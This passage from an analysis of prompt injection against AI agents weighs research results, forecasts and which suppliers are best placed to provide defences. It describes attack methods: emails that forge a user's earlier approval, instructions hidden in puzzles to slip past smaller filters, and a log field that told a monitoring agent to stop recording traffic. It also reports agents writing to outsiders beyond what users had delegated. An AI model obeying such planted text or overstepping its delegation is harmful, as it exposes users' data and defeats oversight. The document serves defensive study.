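The proof assumes that an attacker can produce exactly the same evidence as a genuine request, and that nothing the agent can check distinguishes the two. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown this for every deployment. A cryptographic signature, a record the agent can look up or a question to the user could each remove the ambiguity. But they argue informally that some ambiguity will remain, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them.

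According to Cross, the paper argues that the problem may be structurally unsolvable because of how language models process language. That overstates the theorem, which would apply equally to a human clerk. The agent in the theorem lacks information that training can't supply.

Real agents often depend on claims they haven't checked. *ARGUS* (2026) points out that users may make ambiguous requests that an agent can't carry out from the prompt alone, so the agent has to take some direction from what it reads. "Deal with whatever my colleague needs" is a request of this kind.

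Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how easily an attacker could exploit this. The user asked an email assistant only for tasks such as summarising, and the attacker wrote emails meant to make the assistant send an email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the assistant and the attacker. Given up to three runs of 15 tries, the attacker succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for emails not adapted to the assistant. The attacker's first email worked 61.4 per cent of the time. The attacker usually forged an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked, unchanged, on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6 per cent.

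These errors were avoidable, unlike those in the theorem. An assistant that could search the user's sent mail could have checked whether the forged message was there, and one that took permission only from the user directly would have refused. The assistant also had standing instructions to send emails without asking the user first, and the experiment counted any email it sent, however harmless, as a success for the attacker. Better training could probably prevent many of these failures, but partly by making the assistant distrust emailed approvals, including real ones.

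Existing training doesn't reliably teach this kind of judgement. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Meta-SecAlign and the original Llama model emails falsely claiming that the assistant already had the user's permission to reply. Llama replied to 54.0 per cent of them and Meta-SecAlign to 88.2 per cent. Meta-SecAlign also replied to 85.1 per cent of emails without the false claim, so the claim wasn't the main reason it replied. Meta-SecAlign's training had made Llama better at calling tools, which may explain part of the increase. Detectors didn't help either. Given only the email, two versions of PromptGuard scored AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5.

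### Attackers look for the gap

Willison argued in September 2022 that a security defence that works 99 per cent of the time is no good, because attackers will find the other 1 per cent. SQL injection has a fix that is certain to work, but nobody can tell whether a patch that relies on another language model is complete. Willison was writing about models that guard other models, but the same objection applies to training.

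Rehberger's attack on Claude Code supports him, since it got through defences that had just stopped every attempt in a commissioned test. But attackers who had 100 attempts at Opus 4.5 still failed in more than a third of scenarios, so there may be gaps that not every attacker can find.

Researchers have known of a similar weakness in image classifiers for more than a decade. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training has made classifiers much harder to fool, but not immune. Bhatt and colleagues cite research suggesting that there may be a fundamental trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini says that if accuracy is 70 per cent, an attacker who tries four times will probably succeed at least once. The chance would be 76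 per cent if the tries were independent.

The record on image classifiers is discouraging, because text gives attackers more freedom than faint pixel changes do. But researchers attacking image classifiers can usually use the model's gradients, which an outsider attacking a closed model doesn't have. A classifier also has to answer every time, while an agent that isn't sure can ask its user. The image record is therefore a strong reason to doubt that training will ever stop every attack, but a poor guide to how often attacks on agents will succeed.

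### How far training might go

Developers are aiming for less than complete protection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it wanted people to trust its browser agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", and that it expected to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

The best evidence that training could remove the problem completely is that newer models resist far more attacks, as GPT-5.6 did against GPT-Red and Opus 5 did in Anthropic's browser test. Progress hasn't been steady. Willison noticed in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4, without added safeguards, stopped 71 per cent of attacks in Anthropic's computer-use test, while the older Sonnet 3.7 stopped 74 per cent. But the improvement since then is too large to be a quirk of one test.

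Developers can also spend more computing power on finding attacks. OpenAI's automated attacker can see the browser agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so it can learn more from each failure than a criminal could. It also improves as OpenAI's models do. But criminals benefit from better models too, and an ordinary commercial model was enough to write the emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment. A developer's advantage is probably greatest against attacks that exploit quirks of its own model, because it can find those quirks and train them away, and smallest against attacks that rely on a plausible lie.

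More capable models may recognise more of those lies, or at least infer more accurately what the user wants. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do something it was allowed to do and also to write to an outsider, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65 per cent of 100 scenarios and the newer GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12 per cent and zero.

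Knowing the user's habits also helped. In a set of 300 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 per cent of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated. When it had first handled one to ten legitimate requests, it carried out 7.0 per cent. Nobody was deceiving the agents in these two tests, so the results are better evidence of judgement than of resistance to attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also warn that an attacker who shaped the early exchanges could use that history to get more improper requests carried out later.

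OpenAI's most persuasive argument against demanding perfection is its comparison of agents with people. Fraudsters deceive employees every day, and companies still find employees useful. But companies don't rely on their employees' scepticism alone. They limit what a new recruit can spend, require a second signature on large payments, and expect someone to ring the supplier when its bank details change. Unlike employees, thousands of copies of an agent also share the same weaknesses, so an email that fools one will probably fool many others before the developer can retrain the model. The comparison is a good argument for using imperfect agents under the kind of controls that companies place on employees.

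### Test scores and real losses

Better test results don't show that real losses are falling. If N is the number of tasks agents carry out, e the average number of attacks per task, p the share of attacks that succeed and d the average damage from each success, then

expected loss = N × e × p × d.

Developers' tests estimate only the share of attacks that succeed, and only for the attacks in the test. That share also depends on who is attacking. If it fell from 4 to 1 per cent while the number of tasks grew tenfold, there would be 2.5 times as many successful attacks, even if attackers tried no harder. The average damage could also grow as people give agents more access.

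Cross cites IBM for an average cost of $5.89 million per prompt injection breach, but doesn't name the study or give the number of breaches. Even if the figure is right, an average per breach can't show whether total losses are rising or falling. Incident counts from companies that run many agents, or claims paid by insurers, would be better evidence.

### Forecasts so far

Most published forecasts predict only that defenders won't stop every attack. In 2022 Willison wrote that he would trust only an enforced separation between instructions and untrusted text, and that people might have to learn to live with the problem. He accepted that someone might find a robust solution at any time, and that stopping 95 per cent of attacks might be enough for some applications. Model providers later added separate system messages for the operator, but in August 2024 he noted that these weren't fully reliable.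 The guarantee he wanted still doesn't exist. He was also "very confident" that adding more AI was the wrong approach. That view has held up less well, because in Anthropic's browser test the company's newer classifiers stopped nearly all the attacks that got past the model.

In December 2025, OpenAI predicted that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but that the real-world risk could keep falling. Its models' later test results are consistent with the first prediction, but can't confirm or refute the second. According to TinyFish's *The Wrong Layer*, by March 2026 OpenAI was assuming that attackers would mislead some agents and was focusing on containing the damage.

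David C warned in the same month as OpenAI that if companies build agents without considering prompt injection, a wave of breaches might follow, as happened with SQL injection. Researchers found EchoLeak, Shadowleak and the Manus flaw, so these flaws aren't evidence that the wave has begun.

Some statements are too vague to score. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Schneier as saying that "zero agentic AI systems" are secure against these attacks, which remains true if "secure" means that no attack ever works. Charles Ye, first author on the role confusion study, says in *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* that there is "a real probability" that the problem is fundamentally unsolvable, but he gives no number or date.

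A question on the forecasting site Manifold, *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, asks when a leading open-weight system will reliably withstand jailbreaks and prompt injection. To qualify, a system must have been out for a while, with no research papers showing how to break it and general agreement that breaking it is hard. The criteria don't require perfection, and they list Linux and Chrome as software that already meets the standard. In mid-September 2025 the odds were 22 per cent by January 2026, 51 per cent by January 2027 and 83 per cent by January 2030. Very few people had bet, and only with play money, so the odds are weak evidence. Metaculus, another forecasting site, doesn't appear to have a question on prompt injection.

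The first deadline almost certainly passed without success. In November, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reported that all eight open-weight models tested were vulnerable. The odds for January 2027 also look too high. The Qwen model trained with SecPO is among the most resistant open-weight models so far, but it is fairly small and new, and adaptive attacks still sometimes succeed against it. The question also requires resistance to jailbreaks, which SecPO wasn't designed to provide.

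## Who is best placed to supply the defence?

No supplier can promise to stop every injection, so a company that runs agents has to decide which parts of its defence to get from whom. Model developers are ahead on some parts and independent suppliers on others, but there are also parts that only the company itself can provide.

### Access to the model

A developer's clearest advantage is that only it can train its own closed models. Training can teach a model to ignore one sentence in an email and still use the rest, while many filters are cruder. In tests by He and colleagues, reported by Help Net Security, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE's training did under one attack on Qwen3-4B. But PromptGuard discards any document it flags, along with the information the agent needs from it, and the agent finished the user's task only 16.19 per cent of the time.

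The developer can also see inside the model as it runs, which is valuable because filters are limited. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) explains that a filter has to answer quickly, so it usually runs on a smaller, less capable model than the one it protects. An attacker can then hide an instruction in a puzzle or role play that only the larger model can decode. A filter as capable as the model would catch more, but it would make every request slower and more expensive.

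In principle, a developer can avoid much of this trade-off by using the large model's own internal activity. If h is the list of numbers that the model has computed by the time it finishes reading an email, a very simple classifier calculates

s = σ(w · h + b),

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. With 8,000 numbers in h, this takes about 8,000 multiplications, compared with billions for the model itself. The classifier also benefits from anything the large model has already decoded. An outsider can build one for an open-weight model, but not for GPT-6 or Claude.

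Developers of closed models also decide how much of a model's written reasoning outsiders can read. This limits tools that depend on that reasoning, such as Meta's AlignmentCheck.

OpenAI's researchers say they also have an advantage in compute. They told MIT Technology Review that they had worked on GPT-Red for more than a year with the resources of one of the world's richest companies, and OpenAI is confident that GPT-Red is a stronger attacker than any imitation. Outsiders can't check the claim, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in it because it sells the models that GPT-Red helped to train. But the claim is plausible, since no outside group has described a training run of that size.

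Outsiders can still do useful training, as the Berkeley group showed with SecPO. But OpenAI's compute gives it a stronger attacker and a wider range of simulated tasks, which probably helps most in finding attacks that nobody has described yet.

Jessica Ji studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and works for neither kind of supplier. She told MIT Technology Review that the GPT-Red results "look very promising". She also expects human expertise to remain very important, and wants to know where human testing is most needed. Security companies can hire human testers as easily as OpenAI can.

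### Attack data

Developers learn from attacks on their own products. Anthropic, for example, adds attacks from live use to Claude's training. Security companies also have large collections of attacks. Check Point (2025) credits Lakera's game Gandalf with more than 80 million attack patterns, and F5 (2025), which sells software for delivering and protecting applications, adds over 10,000 patterns a month to its library.

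Neither company says how many of the attacks worked or how many differ in more than wording. In the experiments by He and colleagues, thousands of successful attacks used few distinct strategies, so the 80 million may also contain relatively few. Gandalf's attacks are also direct injections, so they are less useful for defending against hostile emails and web pages.

A security company that already filters its customers' email has a better source of hostile messages, and it can inspect them before any agent reads them, whichever model the agent uses. Proofpoint, which sells protection for email and other workplace communication, bought the AI security firm Acuvity in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Proofpoint acquires Acuvity to secure AI and agent-driven workflows* (2026). The combined company could connect incoming emails with an agent's later actions.

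For now, model developers probably have better data on indirect injection. They can often see both the hostile text and the model's response, so they can learn which attacks work. A filter at the edge of the network may receive only the text. But developers and security vendors keep most of their data private, and nobody has published a comparison.

### What only the customer knows

Neither model developers nor security vendors start out knowing who in a company should see which files. Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the data-security firm Concentric AI, argues in Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026) that the company controls this access. In his view, guardrails and injection detectors reduce bad outcomes but never eliminate them, whereas an agent can't leak a file it can't read. He recommends giving each agent its own identity and correcting overly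 broad file permissions before connecting an assistant. Concentric AI sells software for this work, but a company can often make a good start with the access controls it already has.

Red Hat makes a related criticism of the instruction hierarchy. The model's developer fixes the ranks, and how the model uses them, during training. But Red Hat argues that the people who design the whole system of agents should decide how far to trust each stream of data.

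Clubic reports an example from Adrien Merveille, Check Point's technical director for France. A company used agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. The logs recorded details of web requests, including fields that visitors could fill with any text. Attackers used such a field to tell the agent to stop recording their traffic for ten minutes, and it did. A developer might reasonably train a model to distrust web pages but trust a company's own logs. Only someone who knew how this company's logs worked could tell that visitors wrote part of them.

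Microsoft and Google are partial exceptions, because they host many customers' mailboxes and documents as well as supplying the assistant. They already hold the records of who may read what. EchoLeak showed that those records aren't enough, since Copilot had permission to read the private data it leaked.

Public guidance also assigns most of the work to the company that builds or runs the application. OWASP's entry on prompt injection recommends instructions that limit the model's role, output formats that code can check, filters, minimal privileges, human approval for risky actions, labels on outside content, and regular attack tests. A company can do all of this without access to the model's weights. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C likewise advises application builders to limit the damage from successful attacks.

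But companies can get these limits wrong. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, describes a conference talk by OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel. Fogel said that in some attacks, a list of approved commands made the attacker's job easier because the agent needed only commands already on the list. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of its own sandbox. He also said that some attacks work when an agent has only two of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

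Fogel wants monitoring that works as fast as the agents do, automatic ways to stop them, and credentials that expire quickly. He believes most organisations are deploying agents "faster than they can govern them". He works for Pillar Security, which sells tools for testing and governing agents, so he has an interest in saying so. But his examples are a fair warning to any company that treats a list of permitted commands as a complete defence.

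### Several models and quick repairs

A company that uses models from three developers gets three sets of safeguards, each tested differently. Independent suppliers have a clear advantage in serving such a company, at least in convenience. SentinelOne's *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* describes how Prompt Security, a firm it was buying, applies the same protections to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to models on a customer's own machines. Prompt Security's gateway also checks traffic between AI applications and more than 13,000 known tool servers, gives each server a risk score, and can block or edit that traffic.

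In its announcement about the security firm CalypsoAI, F5 quotes the research firm Gartner: "Enterprises must retain independence from any single AI model or hosting provider". This independence makes it easier to change models later, but it doesn't make the models equally safe. With the same detector, more attacks succeed against a weaker model, so a company still has to test each combination of model and detector.

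Trevor Welsh, vice president of products at the security firm WitnessAI, makes the fullest case against relying on developers alone. In *Why Relying on AI Providers Isn’t Enough to Protect Against Prompt Injection* (2024), he argues that developers build for everyone, fix flaws slowly, protect only their own models, and show customers little of how their defences work. He writes that a separate product can offer rules for a particular industry and a record of every request and response. Welsh's company sells such products, and he gives no test results showing that they stop more attacks.

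His point about logs is strong. If an agent forwards a confidential file, the company needs to find out what the agent read beforehand and whether other employees received the same email. An independent log covering all its models would make that much easier. But the log would also collect a lot of sensitive material in one place, so the company would have to protect it.

The argument about speed is only partly right, because a security firm has to know about an attack before it can add a rule to its detector. If the attack is already public or the firm's own researchers found it, the firm can often add that rule before the developer finishes its fix. But Aim didn't publish EchoLeak until Microsoft had repaired it, so until then other security firms had nothing to write a rule from.

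Developers are better placed than independent vendors once they have a fix. When Microsoft repaired Copilot, its customers didn't have to install anything. A rule in a separate detector protects only that detector's customers, and an attacker may get round it by rewording the attack. A developer can retrain the model on many variations of the attack, though that takes longer and customers benefit only when they move to the new version.

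### Who gains from the test results?

Security companies need customers to believe that models are unsafe on their own and that add-on products work. Check Point claims that Lakera's product has a detection rate above 98 per cent and a false alarm rate below 0.5 per cent. In tests by Palit and Woods about a year earlier, the product caught only half the attacks, and its false alarm rate was more than ten times as high as Check Point claims. The product may have improved, and the attacks were different, but such a large gap is a good reason to ask what Check Point measured.

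Even if it matched Check Point's rates, a detector that scanned a million documents, 100 of them malicious, would raise 98 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

CrowdStrike (2025) likewise claims "up to 99% efficacy" against injections and other attacks for the detector from Pangea, another firm it agreed to buy. The figure comes from internal tests, according to a footnote. Since "up to" makes 99 per cent the highest result, some tests probably had lower results.

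Developers have the opposite interest, since they want customers to trust their models with more work. They also choose most of the tests whose results they publish. An outsider can run the same test on models from different developers, as Lakera did with its index of 128 models. The best, xAI's Grok 4.7, failed on 8.3 per cent of the requests, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5 were also below 10 per cent. The worst failed on 62 per cent.

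That spread suggests that a buyer could gain more from changing models than from adding a mediocre filter. Merveille, whose company sells extra protection for models, drew a different lesson for Clubic. He advised against using a model without such protection, and asked whether anyone would get into a car with an 8 per cent chance of hitting a tree. The comparison exaggerates the risk, because the 8 per cent applies only to deliberately hostile requests.

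University researchers have less to gain from either answer, although some build defences of their own. A team drawn from rival developers, such as Nasr and colleagues, can also help, because no single developer can easily shape the results in its favour.

### Open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can replace an old version for everyone. But anyone can download a copy of an open-weight model, change it and keep running it for years, and those copies stay the same when the developer releases a more resistant version. A company may also have fine-tuned its copy for a particular job, in which case the developer's test results no longer apply to it.

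If a fifth of the companies still running an old version switched to the new one each month, about 26 per cent of the original group (0.8⁶) would still be using the old version after six months. Companies could switch much more slowly than this, since one that has tested its application thoroughly on one model has a reason to keep that model.

Open weights also let people other than the developer train a model. PIPETTE and SecPO retrained Qwen models that others had developed, and an operator with engineers and a few GPUs could do the same. Most operators probably won't, so somebody has to turn the research into a product.

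A security company may soon try to train models against prompt injection. On 18 November 2026, Palo Alto Networks announced an agreement to buy Applied Compute for $4.5 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). Applied Compute's platform lets companies further train open-weight models and run them. Palo Alto Networks wants to help customers deploy models with security built in. If that includes training against injections, an independent supplier will be building the defence into model weights, which so far mostly model developers have done.

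Attackers can download the weights too, and practise on them in private for as long as they like. This is a disadvantage, but open weights also let outsiders find problems that affect closed models. An outside team discovered a version of the fake chain of thought while attacking OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, and GPT-Red's version also worked on OpenAI's closed models.

If an operator can't retrain its copy of an open-weight model, the only defences it can update are detectors and limits on the agent. Independent suppliers therefore have their strongest position with open-weight models, although an open-source detector also becomes outdated unless somebody keeps updating it.

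### Buying the independent suppliers

Many of the best-known independent suppliers now belong to larger companies. In April 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it had agreed to buy Protect AI, whose detector appears in several of the academic tests. Similar deals followed quickly. The most unusual came in March 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications.

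| Buyer | Company bought | Agreement announced | Stage of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 28 April 2025 | Completed 22 July 2025 |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 | Expected to close in SentinelOne's third quarter of fiscal 2026 |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | Completed by 29 September 2025 |
| Check Point | Lakera | 16 September 2025 | Since completed |
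| CrowdStrike | Pangea | 16 September 2025 | Since completed |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | 9 March 2026 | Not yet closed when announced |

Check Point has completed its acquisition of Lakera (*Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world’s AI transformation*), and Infosecurity Magazine lists Pangea as acquired. Cato Networks bought Aim, the firm that discovered EchoLeak, according to Ynetnews (*Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*).

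Five of the six buyers in the table are established security or networking companies, not developers of leading general-purpose models, so their products can stay independent of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But their customers may lose independent testing of the defences they buy. F5 sells both a tool that attacks a customer's AI system and the guardrails that are supposed to stop such attacks, and advertises that a customer can turn the attack results into guardrail settings with a few clicks. This is convenient, but the company that finds the problems also profits from selling the guardrails and may end up judging whether they work.

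Promptfoo has a more direct conflict of interest. According to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026), people use its tools to compare models from different developers, including Anthropic and Google. A company using Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI and a rival would be relying on a tool that OpenAI owns.

OpenAI has promised to keep developing the open-source project, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026) reports that the current tools will remain free. Outsiders can therefore read the code and look for bias. It would be harder for them to notice if OpenAI gave less attention to attacks that its own models handle badly. There is no evidence that it has done this, and OpenAI's money and knowledge of attacks could also improve the tools.

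The deal does show that OpenAI doesn't consider model training sufficient. It plans to build Promptfoo's automated tests into Frontier, its platform for building and running agents, so that customers can look for injections, data leaks and misuse of tools before deployment. According to OpenAI, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already used Promptfoo. These companies wanted to test their own applications even though the developers had tested the models.

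There is demand for these products. Gartner forecasts that spending on products that secure AI systems and agents will grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $16.4 billion in 2030, or about 56 per cent a year, according to Help Net Security's *Fortinet expands AI security portfolio with Virtue AI acquisition* (2026). Only part of that money would go towards stopping prompt injection, because the same products often also find unapproved AI tools, prevent employees from pasting in confidential data, and produce records for auditors. A customer may buy one for those reasons and get an injection detector as an extra.

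The purchases are weaker evidence that the detectors work. F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI and expected no material effect on its revenue or operating results. CrowdStrike paid a reported $260 million for Pangea, about 0.6 per cent of the $43.9 billion it offered in November 2026 for the cloud security company Zscaler. These prices are low enough that a large security company could buy a detector mainly to meet new demand from its customers.

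### SQL injection, spam and viruses

Older security problems offer some guidance on who ends up supplying a defence. SQL injection is the closest in mechanism. Database makers supplied the fix, the parameterised query, but each website's programmers had to use it.

Security companies supplied web application firewalls as a supplement. These firewalls inspect incoming requests for patterns that resemble known attacks. They are useful for an old application that nobody can repair properly, but they don't make it secure. Red Hat compares AI guardrails to these firewalls. If the comparison holds, model developers and application builders would supply the lasting defence, and independent tools would cover the gaps.

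The comparison breaks down because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. ASIDE, the research design that Red Hat favours, is an attempt to build one. A model normally turns each token into a list of numbers e. ASIDE leaves e unchanged for an instruction but uses

e′ = R e

for data, where R is a fixed rotation. Since rotation preserves lengths and angles, the data tokens keep the same relationships to one another, but they point in different directions from the instruction tokens. The application decides which text to rotate.

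Someone has to fine-tune the model to understand the rotation, and for a closed model that means the developer. The application builder then has to label the text correctly. This would divide responsibility much as it is divided with databases. Red Hat expects that most model vendors might support fixed rotations if the method became standard. Even then, the model would only have learned to treat rotated text as data and might not always do so, whereas a database keeps data separate from instructions every time.

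Email spam suggests that the company running the service might supply the defence. A classic spam filter counts how often words appear in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the evidence:

log odds of spam = log prior odds + Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ].

If a word appears in 4 per cent of spam messages and 0.5 per cent of legitimate ones, finding it in a message makes the odds that the message is spam eight times higher. The formula works surprisingly well even though it wrongly treats words as independent. Large mail services can improve on it because they handle enormous numbers of messages and learn from users who mark mail as spam. They can also judge the sender's reputation and build the filter into the inbox, so most people never consider buying one.

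For agents, the closest equivalent to the mail service is the company that runs the finished product, such as Microsoft with Copilot. That company doesn't have to be the model's developer. Businesses still buy extra email protection from firms such as Proofpoint, so built-in filters haven't removed the market for independent ones.

But a spam filter can make many more mistakes and still be useful. If one advertisement gets through, the user deletes it, and if the filter catches a genuine message, the user can usually find it in the junk folder. An injection that gets through may cause an agent to send a file before anyone looks. Spammers also send huge numbers of similar messages, which provide plenty of training data, while someone who wants one executive's documents may send a single email unlike any the filter was trained on.

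Antivirus software developed differently. Early products mostly compared files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious programs, and later ones also watched what programs did. People bought this protection separately until Microsoft began including full antivirus software in Windows 8 in 2012. Many home users then had little reason to pay for another product. Businesses kept buying from specialists because they wanted to manage thousands of machines together and investigate attacks. CrowdStrike built its business on monitoring what programs do, and presents its purchase of Pangea as an attempt to repeat that success with AI.

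Developers could follow Microsoft and include good detectors with every model at no extra charge, as Anthropic already does in its browser extension. Independent firms would then have to sell what developers don't provide, such as one set of controls for several models. That seems likely for businesses, and it would leave a smaller market for firms that sell only a basic injection filter.

Antivirus is a poor guide to how well such a filter would work, though. A signature can identify an exact copy of a malicious file, but an attacker can reword a malicious instruction in endless ways. Windows can also stop a program from opening a protected file, whatever the program contains, but a model has no comparable barrier between the text it reads and the decisions it makes.

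Independent security firms also have less access to closed language models than to Windows. Microsoft lets other companies' antivirus products connect deeply to Windows, so they can inspect programs as they run. Deep access carries risk, as CrowdStrike showed in July 2024 when a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But it allowed independent antivirus firms to compete on closer to equal terms. A firm protecting a closed language model has to work mostly with the model's inputs and outputs.
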